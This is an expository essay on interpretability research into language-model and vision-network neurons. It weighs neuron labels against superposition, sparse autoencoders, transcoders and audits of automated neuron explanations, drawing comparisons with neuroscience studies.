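A heart has a clear boundary, and a neuron in a neural network has an even sharper one, since anyone can list exactly which weights belong to it. But the heart does most of the work of pumping blood, while a neuron may do only part of a job that it shares with many others.

The heart's two known jobs are also closely related. The heart releases the hormone when it is stretched, and the hormone reduces the volume of fluid the heart has to pump. Someone who knew only about the pumping could have seen why a second job like this would be useful, so a partial account of the heart is a decent guide to the rest of it. But knowing that the InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces and cat legs would not lead anyone to expect it to respond to the fronts of cars too. Because a partial account of a polysemantic neuron may be no guide at all to what is missing, the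 comparison with the heart makes incomplete knowledge of neurons look safer than it is.

In another respect, the comparison makes neurons look harder to understand than they are. A physiologist can observe only a little of what happens in a living heart, but a researcher can read every weight and activation in a network. Olah said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he sometimes feels lucky compared with neuroscientists. He can record every neuron on as much data as he likes, switch any of them off and on again, and look up the exact strength of every connection. The connections also don't change while he studies them.

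Nanda described an experiment that would be impossible in a brain. Researchers ask a language model which sport Michael Jordan plays, and then ask the same question about Babe Ruth. They run the Ruth question again with one piece of the network set to the activations it had during the Jordan question. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that piece probably carries the relevant knowledge.

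Still, the results of simple experiments can be misread. Nanda's example was a well-known study in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave directions to Rome, as if the researchers had replaced the old fact with a new one. Later work suggested that they had left the old fact in place and added a stronger signal for Rome. When asked where Barack Obama was born after a mention of the Eiffel Tower, the model could answer "Rome". The edit did affect the output, but more than one change inside the model could have produced that effect.

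### Transistors for Donkey Kong

Neuroscience's methods fell short even when researchers had perfect access to a machine that engineers already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested these methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. The chip has 3,510 transistors of the kind they studied. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

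First they disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each into the "on" state, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference. Another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and the remaining 186 stopped only one. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that a transistor in this last group was specific to one game, such as Donkey Kong.

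Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors help carry out simple operations such as addition, and one game happened to need an operation at startup that the others did not. Testing different games would probably have produced a different list of "specific" transistors.

Jonas and Kording also recorded when each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors followed brightness closely, much as some brain cells follow a property of an image. Yet none of the five they give as examples is directly related to brightness. The pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

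Researchers use both methods on artificial neurons, through top examples and interventions, and their choice of test can affect what they conclude. Neuron 10,436 looked like a neuron for calendar years when tested on web pages and chats, and like one for sums ending in 7 when tested on addition problems. If it more generally helps produce numbers that end in 7, each description resembles "Donkey Kong transistor" in that it fits the test results but misstates the component's function.

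Jonas and Kording warn against generalising freely from processors. All the transistors they studied are of one type, and each does something so simple that its role depends almost entirely on its place in the circuit. An artificial neuron can have thousands of weights, so it can be much more selective in what it responds to. The experiment therefore shows that a label can look well supported by the usual evidence and still be wrong, but not that labels for neurons are wrong.

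Jonas and Kording think their results would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one calculation, while they disabled its parts. Researchers can often come closer to this with a language model by giving it thousands of addition problems and nothing else. A narrow test makes the result easier to interpret, but it doesn't show what the neuron does in other tasks, so researchers need many different narrow tests.

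Jonas and Kording also discuss what it would mean to understand part of a system. One standard is to describe its inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other accurately enough that an artificial part could replace it. The handmade curve neurons nearly meet this standard for drawn shapes, but not for colour and texture. A mechanical pump is a similarly incomplete replacement for a heart, because it can move blood but doesn't make hormones.

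### Cells for Jennifer Aniston

The best-known labeled neurons are in human brains. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and some patients agree to look at pictures while researchers record from single cells. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quiroga et al., 2005) reported cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, that fired in response to very different pictures of the same person or landmark. The most famous cell responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. Some of the cells also responded to the written name. A later study found responses to spoken names too, and researchers now call these cells concept cells.

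A cell that fires on one person out of about a hundred things may still fire on many others that nobody showed it. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how many. Let a be the share of all the things a person can recognise that make a given cell fire. Suppose the cell fires on r out of S pictures. If every value of a is equally likely beforehand, the probability density of a after the experiment is

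f(a) = (S + 1) × C(S, r) × aʳ(1 − a)ˢ⁻ʳ

where C(S, r) is the number of ways to choose r pictures out of S. For a cell that fires on one picture in 100, the most likely value of a is 1%. Waydo and colleagues assumed that an adult can recognise between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, so 1% would mean 100 to 300 of them.

They then extended the method to whole recording sessions, so that it also counted cells that had not fired on anything. The data came from 1,425 units in 11 patients, where a unit is a single cell or a few cells whose signals could not be separated. The average estimate of a was 0.54%, or roughly 50 to 150 things per cell. With a less strict threshold for firing, the average was 1.2%, which more than doubles the range.

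Waydo and colleagues regard the estimate as an upper bound. Electrodes tend to miss cells that hardly ever fire, and the pictures showed people and places the patients knew well, which these cells respond to more readily. *Discover* magazine reported a lower figure from Quiroga, a few dozen things per cell. The cells may also track what a person has recently seen or finds familiar, in which case a cell might respond to only one or a few out of perhaps hundreds of things at a time.

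The calculation assumes that a cell either responds or doesn't. *Single-neuron mechanisms of neural adaptation in the human temporal lobe* casts some doubt on this. It reports cells that responded with different strengths to several pictures from narrow categories, such as insects or clothes. A varied set of celebrities and landmarks would tend to hide these differences, because it contains few things that are nearly alike.

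When a concept cell responds to several things, at least some of them are related. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) lists cells that responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who acted together in *Friends*, to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, and to both the Eiffel Tower and the Leaning Tower of Pisa. In this respect, a concept cell may be more like the heart than like the neuron that responds to cats and cars.

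The pictures that make a cell fire are not always related in a way an outsider could guess. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a cell that fired on Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both played opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not on Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think such cells record associations from a person's own experience, which need not follow any category. Other researchers have recently proposed that some of these cells respond to visual features that certain faces share. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the study behind this proposal showed each picture only once and used a weak criterion for a response, and that the cells fired too late to be involved in seeing the face. Researchers can therefore agree on which pictures make a cell fire and still disagree about what it represents.

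Olah and his colleagues found similar neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned from pictures and text. One fired on photographs of Donald Trump and on his written name. Researchers can test a neuron like this on every photograph they have of Trump's relatives, rivals and lookalikes, and record even the weakest activations, whereas at a patient's bedside they are limited to a hundred pictures and half an hour.

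## The case that the neuron is the wrong unit to explain

A neuron may have no simple explanation even if we can test it on every available photograph. Neuron 4e:55, in one of InceptionV1's later layers, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rule out a subtle shared property, such as a shape common to a cat's face and a car's radiator grille, because feature visualization produces the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

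A label can list all three, but the list does little to explain the neuron's connections. The weight between two neurons is a single number. If one neuron detects only wheels and the other detects only cars, a large positive weight means that wheels count as evidence of a car. Olah and colleagues consider the case where each neuron has five meanings. The weight then stands for 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can consider one at a time because any change to the weight changes all 25. Some may be useful to the network, while others may be side effects that it has to cancel elsewhere. With a third such neuron in the chain, there are 125 possible paths. Researchers could read a curve detector's weights largely because the neurons at both ends had one clear meaning.

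Critics of neuron labels conclude more broadly from cases like this that the network's own units are features spread over many neurons, so even a very long description of one neuron describes the wrong thing. Their main argument is based on superposition.

### Three features in two neurons

Imagine a layer that has two neurons but has to represent three features: dog, cat and car. Each feature is either present or absent, and training has arrived at these activations:

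| Picture contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |

Neither neuron is a car detector. Even so, three neurons in the next layer can tell the features apart, if n₁ and n₂ are the two activations:

dog = ReLU(n₁ − n₂)

cat = ReLU(n₂ − n₁)

car = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

For a picture of a car, the results are 0, 0 and 1. For a picture of a dog, they are 1, 0 and 0, because ReLU turns the −1 for cat into zero. The next layer's results are correct as long as each picture contains only one of the three.

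Interference appears when two features are present together. A dog and a cat in the same picture make both neurons output 1, as a car does. The next layer detects a car and neither animal, and no later layer can correct the error from these two neurons alone. A dog and a car together make the neurons output 2 and 1. The next layer detects both, but its car neuron outputs 2 instead of 1.

How much this matters depends on how often features appear together. If each feature independently appears in one picture in 100, only about 3 pictures in 10,000 contain more than one, so the network can represent an extra feature and rarely make mistakes. But if each feature appeared in half of the pictures, half of all pictures would contain at least two, and the arrangement would be nearly useless. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active together.

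The features in this example overlap heavily because they share only two neurons. In a Llama layer with 14,336 neurons, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by only about 1%, where 0% means a right angle and 100% means the same direction. Features can therefore share neurons with much less interference, although small overlaps can still add up when many features are active.

Olah and colleagues found what looks like a real case in InceptionV1. A neuron in layer 4c detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and no neuron detects cars as cleanly. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't be due to difficulty telling them apart. Olah and colleagues think the mixing saves neurons for more important tasks, and that later layers can still recover the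 dog feature as long as dogs and cars don't appear together.

This is a problem even for a label that predicts a neuron's activations perfectly. In the example, "dogs or cars" exactly describes when neuron 1 fires, but whether its firing is evidence of a dog or of a car depends on neuron 2, which no description of neuron 1 alone can include. In a real layer, one neuron might contribute slightly to thousands of features, and its meaning on a given input would depend on thousands of other neurons.

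### Polysemanticity is not the same as superposition

Superposition is one possible explanation of the polysemanticity that researchers observe. Suppose the two-neuron layer stores only two features. A dog produces activations n₁ = 2 and n₂ = 1, and a car produces n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2. Each neuron fires for both dogs and cars, so both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the layer has as many neurons as features. The next layer can calculate the dog feature as (2n₁ − n₂)/3, which gives the right answer even when a picture contains both.

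Barez and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that polysemantic neurons can form even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Neurons would still be an awkward unit in that case, but the remedy would be much simpler, because researchers would need to find a better set of directions with no more directions than there are neurons.

A neuron can also look polysemantic because people lack the right concept. Someone who had never heard of wind chill might be puzzled by a neuron that fires on reports of both calm, freezing days and milder, windy ones. Barez and colleagues point out that networks may use concepts that have no natural description in human language.

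Superposition can also occur in neurons that don't seem polysemantic. Barez and colleagues say that superposition implies polysemanticity, which is true when the features that share a neuron are unrelated. But if the three features in the example were terriers, poodles and spaniels, both neurons would fire only on dogs, and the label "dogs" would seem to fit them well. The extra curve features that Gorton found in InceptionV1 may be such a case. So a neuron with a tidy label may still be only part of how the network represents something.

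### The evidence from language models

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to look for concepts in Pythia, a family of small language models. These probes are simple classifiers that try to detect a concept from the activations of only a few neurons. Many of the neurons responded to several unrelated things, but a small group could often pick out a concept cleanly. We would expect this result if the models stored features in superposition, but it would also fit a case without superposition, such as two features spread across two neurons.

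*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) extended one of these tests to 1,500 two-word phrases and compared neurons with the features of a transcoder. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input using a few active features. The neurons that best matched a phrase scored 0.988 at separating text with the phrase from text without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But in the top example of each selected unit, the transcoder's feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron almost never did.

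So a neuron can respond reliably to a phrase but even more strongly to something else, and its label would then describe the something else. The result was different for Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons because it divides its MLP layers into "experts" and uses only some of them for each token. Its neurons matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases. This fits the superposition account, since features need to share neurons less when a network has more of them.

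### What sparse autoencoders recovered

If features are directions, researchers can try to find the directions. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns a layer's activations into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, which should come close to the original activations. In the standard version, training minimises

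(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where λ determines how heavily the program penalises active features.

In the example with three features, suppose both neurons output 1. The autoencoder could represent this as a dog plus a cat, each with strength 1, for a sum of 2. It could also represent it as a car with strength √2, or about 1.41, since every direction has length 1. The penalty is smaller for the car, so the autoencoder would use that. This is usually right if dogs and cats rarely appear together, but wrong for a picture that contains both. The autoencoder therefore relies on features rarely appearing together, which is also what makes superposition workable.

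According to Barez and colleagues, autoencoders have recovered millions of features from large language models. Many respond to one thing much more consistently than neurons do, and researchers have changed models' behaviour by adjusting some of them. These successes persuaded much of the field to move from neurons to features. They are weaker evidence for superposition itself, since autoencoders can find interpretable features even without superposition, as Barez and colleagues note.

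### Features that split, disappear or change

The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on its size. A small one might have a single feature for the word "bank", and a larger one might split it into "investment bank" and "river bank". That split is an improvement, but others produce features that merely track particular words. No size is an obvious stopping point, so it is unclear which set of features the network "really" uses.

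A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which fails to fire on "short" because a feature for that word fires instead. The penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active feature than for two. Someone who looked only at the general feature's top examples would mistake it for a perfect detector of words that start with S.

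Perhaps most seriously, training a second autoencoder on the same data from a different random start can produce many different features. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half stay the same. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary a lot. Features can differ between runs partly because, when many feature directions overlap, several combinations can reproduce the same activations. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show which combination the network uses.

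Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this instability in transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They trained pairs that differed only in their random start and counted the features in one that had a close match in the other. They found 9,800 matches when the transcoders had about 32,000 features, and only 22,000 when they had about a million. Making the transcoder about 30 times larger thus little more than doubled the number of stable features, to roughly the 20,480 units the layer already has if each neuron's positive and negative directions are counted separately.

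Some features appear in one training run of an autoencoder and not in the next. Such features are partly arbitrary, which weakens the critics' objection that a neuron is an arbitrary unit of description. A neuron also belongs to the network that researchers are trying to explain, whereas an autoencoder is a second network that reproduces the first one's activations only approximately.

### Features that turn out to be neurons

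Most of the transcoder features that reappeared were close copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if the direction it responds to and the direction it adds to the output both closely match those of one neuron. They looked for neuron features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the later layers, these were a minority of all features but accounted for about half of all feature activity. They were much less common in early layers. In the Gemma 3 family, their share of activity in late layers rose from 57.9% in the smallest model to 82.8% in the largest.

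Neuron features also had most of the effect on the network in one case where researchers already knew which neurons mattered. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the matching transcoder features, the model's addition accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features that wrote to the same part of the output had no strong effect.

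They also tried using the neurons themselves as the small set of active features. In each layer they kept only the most strongly active neurons for each token and added a simple learned correction. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, although the transcoders reproduced the MLP blocks' outputs more accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what a transcoder captures does not affect the model's behaviour.

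These results don't show that neurons have only one meaning. In an automated test of how consistent a unit's examples are, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range. Neuron features also fired only about a third as often as the neurons they matched. A neuron feature may therefore be roughly the neuron without its weaker and more mixed responses. If so, a label based on top examples can describe a late-layer neuron's strongest activations well but the rest poorly.

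Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a case that favours the critics. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", no neuron in layer 22 stands only for red. Three polysemantic neurons are active instead, and the transcoder combines small groups of neurons into features that mean "red". When such a feature was active, the neurons' activations formed a cluster separate from their activations in unrelated uses. The combination of neurons carried the meaning, as in the example of the dog, the cat and the car. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence and are unsure how far the model itself uses such features.

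### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues defend neurons differently, by measuring how many a model needs for a particular task. Earlier comparisons, which suggested that a circuit made of neurons must be far larger than one made of autoencoder features, often used the entries of an MLP block's output instead of its neurons. Using the activations inside the block, which are the neurons, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's contribution closed most of the remaining gap with autoencoder features.

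They mainly tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They kept the neurons in a proposed circuit and set all the others to their average activations, to see whether the model still preferred the right verb. Then they set the circuit's neurons to their averages and kept the others, which should remove the preference if the circuit is complete. A circuit of about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly.

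However, the neurons in a small circuit need not each have only one meaning. Short sentences about athletes and managers may involve only one of a neuron's several uses, so 200 polysemantic neurons could also pass the test. The result shows that neurons are a practical unit for explaining a narrow task, but not that anyone could describe what those 200 neurons do in all other text.

The same study suggests that the natural unit is sometimes a group of neurons. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with large contributions, picked out 23 with particularly meaningful labels, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Adjusting five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made it name the capitals of other states. The labels of individual neurons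 do not always match their group. For example, one neuron in the "say Austin" group has a label about words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### One explanation for each meaning

Researchers could write several phrases for a neuron when one cannot cover all its meanings. Liu and colleagues do this with NeuronScope, published in January 2026. Like other methods, it starts from a neuron's top examples. A language model writes broad descriptions of them that keep every plausible pattern, then breaks these into single conditions, such as "fires on the # symbol". A clustering program groups similar conditions, and each group counts as one meaning. Finally, the language model revises each meaning's explanation up to five times, writing eight new versions each time and using their simulation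 scores as feedback.

They applied the method to four layers in each of three models, using the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. They found between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The average simulation score ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model and layer, after revisions to the explanations had raised it by 0.05 to 0.10.

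These scores compare NeuronScope only with a version of itself that skips the revisions, so they don't show how much a list improves on a single label. They also rate each explanation separately rather than measuring how well the whole list predicts the neuron. Neurons that are active unusually often may well have more meanings than others, so the averages might not hold for a typical neuron.

The number of meanings a method finds in a neuron depends on how it divides them. For one neuron in layer 5 of Llama, the label from Choi and colleagues lists American cities such as Corvallis, Rolla and Stillwater, often mentioned near the name of a university. NeuronScope gives the same neuron three explanations: the word "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and the names of any towns in the world. All three are guesses at how general a single meaning is. The cities in the original label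 are all college towns, so the single label "American college towns" might cover most of the neuron's strongest responses.

Even a perfect list of a neuron's meanings would not explain its connections to other neurons. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them might link any of 25 pairs of meanings, and the lists would not show which pairs the network uses. NeuronScope answers the complaint that labels are too short, but it does not address the objection that the neuron is the wrong unit to explain.

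### Training networks that share less

Researchers can also try to prevent polysemantic neurons from forming. One early attempt, which Barez and colleagues describe, was an activation function called SoLU, in which a strongly active neuron suppresses the others in its layer. More neurons came to have a single meaning, but superposition remained. The suppressed neurons still carried many mixed features at low strength, and a later step that rescales the activations could amplify those features again.

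Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the weights instead. They trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many features. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

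One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit uses two neurons in the first MLP layer. One fires on any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, then carries the type of mark to the end of the text. Gao and colleagues could draw the whole circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections. This is about as close as anyone has come to a complete account of what particular neurons contribute to a language model's answer.

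Even there, the account is complete only for the task. Gao and colleagues found that only some parts of the circuit still had exactly one meaning across all the code in the training data. More complex tasks involved more mixing. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to any network, or that their models needed to be much wider. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so companies are unlikely to build their best models this way.

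In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how often single weights are also interpretable. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least three-quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than a quarter. On the strictest version of the test, which used several samples of new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao's model and 9.6% in another sparse model had rules that passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

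Training clearly affects how easy a network's parts are to explain. A neuron in an ordinary model may be hard to label because training did not reward the network for keeping its features separate, not because neurons are inherently confusing. But most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models also failed the test, so sparsity alone does not make every part simple.

### The standard for any other unit

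Critics of neuron labels can accept that some neurons have one clear meaning. The curve detectors and the car detector in layer 4c are good candidates. The superposition hypothesis predicts some neurons of this kind, since a common and important feature may get its own neuron. But the critics argue that researchers cannot assume a neuron has one meaning without checking, and that a description of every neuron would still leave out features that exist only in combinations of neurons.

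Those who propose replacing neurons with features as the unit to explain must accept the same demand for evidence. Barez and colleagues suggest asking whether removing an autoencoder feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether changing it affects only that concept. A feature labelled "red" might fail the first test if the model has other ways of representing red, or the third if the feature also affects the word "blood".

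## How well written explanations match what neurons do

Written explanations need to be checked for accuracy, whether they describe neurons or some other unit. OpenAI published the first large set in May 2023, for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. Better systems have since replaced OpenAI's but kept its basic design, and outside researchers have still examined OpenAI's explanations more closely than any others.

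### A score from predicted activations

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI began by running 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recording how strongly each neuron activated on each token. For each neuron, it then gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, listing each token with its activation, and asked for a short explanation.

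GPT-4 was also the simulator. For each token in new excerpts, it assigned a probability to each activation level from 0 to 10, and OpenAI used the average level, weighted by probability, as the prediction. For example, if the simulator put 70% on 0 and 30% on 10, the prediction was 3.

The simulation score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s:

score = average of (a − ā)(s − s̄) / (σₐσₛ)

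Here ā and s̄ are the averages and σₐ and σₛ the standard deviations. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The square of the score is the share of the variation in the real activations that the simulated ones can account for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variation and 0.3 to 9%.

Most neurons fire rarely, so a neuron might not fire on any of a few randomly chosen excerpts. OpenAI therefore tested each explanation mainly on ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random.

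Choi and colleagues reported an average score of 0.151, even on this favourable mix. In most layers, the scores clustered near zero. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. A later count found about 1,700 such neurons, or 0.6% of the total.

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly, that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting ones. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. The method worked less well in later layers, and scores fell sharply when OpenAI applied it to larger models.

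A low score can have several causes. The neuron may have no short explanation, GPT-4 may have missed one that exists, or the simulator may have made poor use of a good one. In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) note that larger simulators did better, but still worse than people. So the average of 0.151 doesn't show that the typical neuron in GPT-2 XL can't be explained.

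Lee and colleagues tried to improve the explanations by giving the explainer its examples in a more natural format, as ordinary text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 it made no significant difference, and every format they tried scored about 0.12. Their simulator was weaker than OpenAI's, so these scores are not directly comparable with 0.151, but they suggest that the prompt's layout was not the main problem.

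Five of the researchers also rated explanations by hand while looking at the neurons' activations in OpenAI's online viewer. They chose neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35 and gave GPT-4's explanations, written from the original prompt, an average of 4.37 out of 5. For neurons selected in the same way, the average simulation score in this study was only 0.23. The weak simulator probably explains part of the difference. Still, an explanation can seem nearly perfect to someone looking at a neuron's activations and be of little help in predicting new ones.

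OpenAI also tried explaining directions instead of neurons. It started from random directions in layer 10 and repeatedly adjusted each one to fit its explanation better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. This supports the critics who say that neurons are the wrong unit, but less strongly than it appears to, because the search selected directions for their scores. It shows that directions with simple explanations exist, but not whether the model uses them.

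### An audit of 300 explanations

Later in 2023, Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues audited OpenAI's explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8, so they tested only ones with which GPT-4 had predicted neurons' activations well.

For the audit, they treated each explanation as the set of all strings that fit it. "Years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000" and "2001", but also "the year before 2002" and endless other phrasings, so they used a sample. They asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and a sentence containing each one. If the explanation was right, the neuron should have fired on all 20.

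They also looked for the opposite kind of error by searching a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired and asking GPT-3.5 whether each fit the explanation. When they checked the resulting test sentences by hand, over 95% were valid. Most of the mistakes involved explanations about spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly because its input isn't split into individual letters, so they used a simple program for those explanations instead.

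On average, neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their explanations (precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the cases in which the neurons fired (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.56, compared with zero when Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons. The explanations therefore contain information about their neurons, but someone who relied on one would often be wrong.

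One of the 300 explanations was "days of the week". The neuron fired on "Wednesday" in the phrase "every Wednesday evening", from a sentence about a weekly music class, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Huang and colleagues then found that it fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and that the days it did not fire on did not follow "on". The neuron may respond to a family of phrases such as "on Monday" and "on Facebook", but this explanation would need exceptions too, because "every Wednesday evening" does not contain "on".

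Other errors were similar. A neuron labelled as firing on the word "most" fired on "most people" but not on "most talented artist". A neuron labelled as firing on colours fired on violet and pink but not on magenta. GPT-4 explained another as firing on "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". To test this, the team wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in one adjective, such as a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron fired about as strongly on large changes as on small ones. It may respond to the size of a change in general, in which case GPT-4's explanation covered only half of a simple concept.

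Errors with opposites like this were a minority; the team found at least six in a set of 100 explanations whose neurons fired on something unexpected. Most often, the neuron fired on inputs unrelated to the explanation but related to each other, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron. Explanations about the form of words rather than their meaning had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

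The audit may slightly underrate the explanations because it counts any activation above zero as firing. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on each of ten weekday names and 0.1 on each of ten unrelated words. The explanation "days of the week" has a recall of only 50%, but weekdays supply 99% of the neuron's output. Cammarata's team accounted for this difference by measuring how much each activation level of a curve detector contributes to its average output. An explanation with a recall of 0.50 could therefore cover most of what the neuron passes on. Weak activations can't explain low precision, though, because a neuron that stays at or below zero on "Thursday" has not fired at all.

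Huang and colleagues then tested whether an explanation fits a group of neurons better than a single neuron. For each explanation, they chose the neurons whose explanations were most similar to it and trained a probe, which learns a weight for each neuron and a threshold for the weighted sum. They did the same with randomly chosen neurons from a single layer.

| Neurons combined | F1 with similar explanations | F1 with random neurons |
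|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Adding neurons helped the random groups much more than the groups chosen by their explanations. With 16 neurons, the chosen groups were hardly better than the random ones. The information needed to recognise a weekday or a colour seems to be spread widely enough through a layer that almost any 16 neurons contain a good part of it. It is therefore less impressive that any particular neuron's activations are related to the concept in its label.

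### How ten examples can miss an error

Huang and colleagues use an example to show how explanations can score at least 0.8 in one test and have a precision of 0.64 in another. If a neuron fired only on "2000" and its explanation was "the years 2000 and 2001", half of the explanation would be wrong and its precision would be 0.50.

OpenAI's test would use ten excerpts. The five with the highest activations all contain "2000", and the simulator predicts them correctly. The error can come to light only if "2001" happens to appear in one of the five random excerpts. If a share p of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance of this is

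1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

when p is small. Suppose one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001". The chance of catching the error is then about 0.5%, so 199 times out of 200 the half-wrong explanation gets a perfect score. The audit catches it easily because it asks for examples that fit the explanation, and about half of them will contain "2001".

The research group EleutherAI makes the same complaint about random counterexamples. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) lists the mix of top and random examples among the tests that nobody should rely on alone. This mix can also miss unrelated causes of firing. If a neuron also fires moderately on website names, but none appear in the five top excerpts or the five random ones, an explanation that mentions only weekdays doesn't score any lower for leaving them out.

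Among the 300 explanations, higher simulation scores did not go with higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), so a user could not have found the most accurate explanations by choosing those with the highest simulation scores. All 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, though, so the score may still distinguish good explanations from terrible ones.

Tests that use examples written by a language model may cover only the most obvious part of what an explanation allows. EleutherAI illustrates this with a neuron-like feature that fires on "stop" after some words but not others. A language model asked for examples may write "don't stop" but never "won't stop". The audit's precision of 0.64 therefore depends on which 20 words GPT-3.5 produced, and a different sample could have given a somewhat higher or lower figure.

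### Information that a neuron encodes and information the network uses

Suppose a neuron passed the audit perfectly, firing on every weekday and on nothing else. We could read from its activation whether the current word is a weekday, so the neuron would encode that information. But the network might still not use the neuron to handle weekdays, just as a car's fuel gauge encodes how much petrol is left, but pushing the needle to "full" doesn't make the car go any further.

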